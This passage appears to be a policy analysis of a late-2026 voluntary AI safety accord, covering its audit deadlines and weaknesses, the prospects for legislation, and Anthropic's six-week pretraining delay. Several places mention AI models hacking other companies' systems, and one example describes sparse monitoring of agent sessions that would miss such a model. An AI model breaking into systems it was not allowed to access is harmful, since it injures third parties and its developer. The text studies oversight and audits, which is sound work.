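| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
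| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The word "aim" comes from the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone from outside had tested any of its controls.

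The accord also limits the auditor to checking whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a developer plans to review one in every thousand sessions in which its agents use the internet. An auditor who finds that it does so can report that the control works, even if that is far too few to catch a model that is hacking someone. Responsible Care's certification had a similar limit.

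Here is how the accord does on the conditions that seemed to matter in other industries:

| Condition | What the accord provides | Strength so far |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Minimum standards that each company sets for itself | Weak |
| Public data | A roadmap, but no commitment to publish the auditor's findings | Weak |
| Independent check | An outside auditor that the company hires | Partial |
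| Cost of exit | No formal penalty, though leaving would attract attention | Weak |
| Credible threat | State and European laws; federal law less certain | Partial |
| Private benefit | Fewer hacks, lawsuits and embarrassing disclosures | Moderate for some risks |

The private benefit to developers may be the accord's best feature. A model that hacks another company can hurt its own developer. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such incidents resemble chemical accidents, which Responsible Care probably reduced, more than routine pollution, which it didn't reduce. The accord could therefore work fairly well against models that break into other people's systems. It gives companies less reason to spend money preventing misuse that would mainly harm strangers and be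 hard to trace to a particular model.

Nothing formal stops a company from leaving the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could in time create the kind of peer pressure that INPO relied on. But they would have to show each other their audit results for that to happen, and under the four commitments those results go only to each company's own board.

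### Who chooses the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it too, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore meet the commitment by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls, agreeing to a narrow set of tests and publicising a favourable result, just as it could by giving an unconnected team wide access. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements, but these gaps are easy to see in the accord's text.

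The companies could fix much of this without a law. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests, as in the Gujarat trial. That would be difficult while few audit firms have the necessary skills. Desai notes that people who understand how models behave often lack experience of auditing controls, and vice versa. A smaller step would be to let the independent board committee choose the auditor, as audit committees do for the accounts of American listed companies. Managers would then have less power to replace a critical auditor, though the company would still pay for the audit.

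Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires by working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators are more likely than a visiting auditor to notice a risk that the company left out of its controls. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to have them, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that often criticizes Anthropic's approach, supports this.

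### The threat of law after the elections

When the companies signed, the threat of federal law looked weak. Duball reported that Trump opposed legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing ("police yourselves"). A few days later, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the new task force was meant to limit regulation. Earlier in the year, the White House (2026) had proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator.

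Mascellino reports that, according to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start".

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

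In Segerson and Miceli's model, the most a firm will spend on voluntary action is the cost of the law to the firm multiplied by the law's chance of passing. Suppose the signatories put the chance of a binding federal safety law passing by the end of Trump's term in January 2029 at 10 per cent before the elections and 25 per cent after them. These numbers are guesses, but with them, the most each company would spend grows two and a half times and is still only a quarter of what the law would cost it.

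The effect of a threatened law also depends on who controls the threat. Trump can more or less promise the companies that no strict law will pass before 2029, because he can veto one. That gives them a good reason to keep him satisfied with the accord, but not to make it more demanding than he wants. The new committee chairs in Congress might want much more, and none of them can promise that the others will drop a bill in return for voluntary action. Lyon and Maxwell's model implies that, in that situation, companies don't always do more when a law becomes more likely.

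State and European laws are a firmer source of pressure, since several are already in force. But if Congress overrode the state laws without passing a law of similar strength, American developers would face less pressure than they did when they signed.

Courts could also give the accord some legal force. Wildeford says that when judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies normally do. If outside audits become normal among the six signatories, a developer that skips them could find it harder to defend itself, even if it never signed. But a signatory might also use a weak audit as a defence. King and Lenox thought this kind of protection attracted dirty chemical companies to Responsible Care.

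In the threat models, companies would rather avoid legislation, but at least one signatory, Anthropic, is asking for it. The law Amodei proposes would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly developers can use new models to build better ones, and allow for slowing frontier development as a whole. Amodei may simply think this is necessary, but Anthropic would also gain if the law imposed on its competitors costs that it already bears. A developer that spends less on safety has the opposite interest, so the same bill could lead one signatory to do more on safety and another to lobby against the bill.

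### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one from September that had called for a slowdown.

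The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

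The six-week delay will probably slow AI progress by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can presumably start the later run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

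The AI Futures Project expects more from another step Anthropic is trying, which is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
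| 60 to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the group behind it wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does. They also leave out the main benefit Anthropic wanted. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the new model, the delay will be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

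The delay is encouraging but limited evidence about voluntary restraint. Anthropic had replaced its unconditional promise to pause with weaker ones nine months earlier, yet it still held back a training run. This suggests that a company can do more than it has publicly promised, as well as less. But outsiders can't check when the run would have started otherwise, which is the same baseline problem as in the environmental programmes. Anthropic also chose the new standard and will decide when it has met it. And Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed legislation, so the delay may have been partly meant to influence Congress.

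Amodei also sets a limit on this restraint, calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if making a model safe took a year and a competitor was ready to release its own.

### What to look for in 2027

All six companies will probably meet the first deadlines, or come close. That will be weak evidence for or against any of the positions, because a company can hire an auditor by 31 December whether or not it takes the accord seriously. Later events should provide better evidence.

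| What to check | Would favour Wildeford's view | Would favour Rost's view |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum standards due in January | Companies adopt similar standards that an outsider can test | Each company writes its own, in general terms, or keeps them private |
| The first audits | Auditors publish some unfavourable findings, and companies fix the problems | Companies keep the findings private, or auditors confirm only that procedures exist |
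| New laws | Congress or more states make the accord's successful practices compulsory | Opponents of a law cite the accord as a reason not to pass one |
| The next serious incident | The developer reports it quickly and the auditor explains which control failed | The victim or a journalist reveals it first, and the developer faces no consequences |

The task force's report will be an early sign of whether voluntary commitments lead to binding rules. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026) says the task force has 120 days, so its report should come around February. A recommendation to write the accord's audits into law would support the idea that voluntary commitments are a first stage of regulation. If the report instead treats the accord as a reason to override state laws, the commitments will have started to block regulation.

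Schuett and colleagues' position depends more on what happens in Europe and California, where developers already have binding duties. It would gain support if regulators used what they learned in 2027 to replace vague phrases such as "healthy risk culture" with specific tests, and those tests caught problems the broad principles had missed. It would lose support if regulators accepted whatever developers wrote because they lacked the staff to question it, or if they issued detailed rules that were obsolete by the next generation of models.

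Amodei's claim that good practice spreads through competition should also be testable within the year. If it is right, at least one rival will adopt embedded evaluators or a waiting period before any law requires them. A rival releasing a clearly better model during Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would be a harder test.
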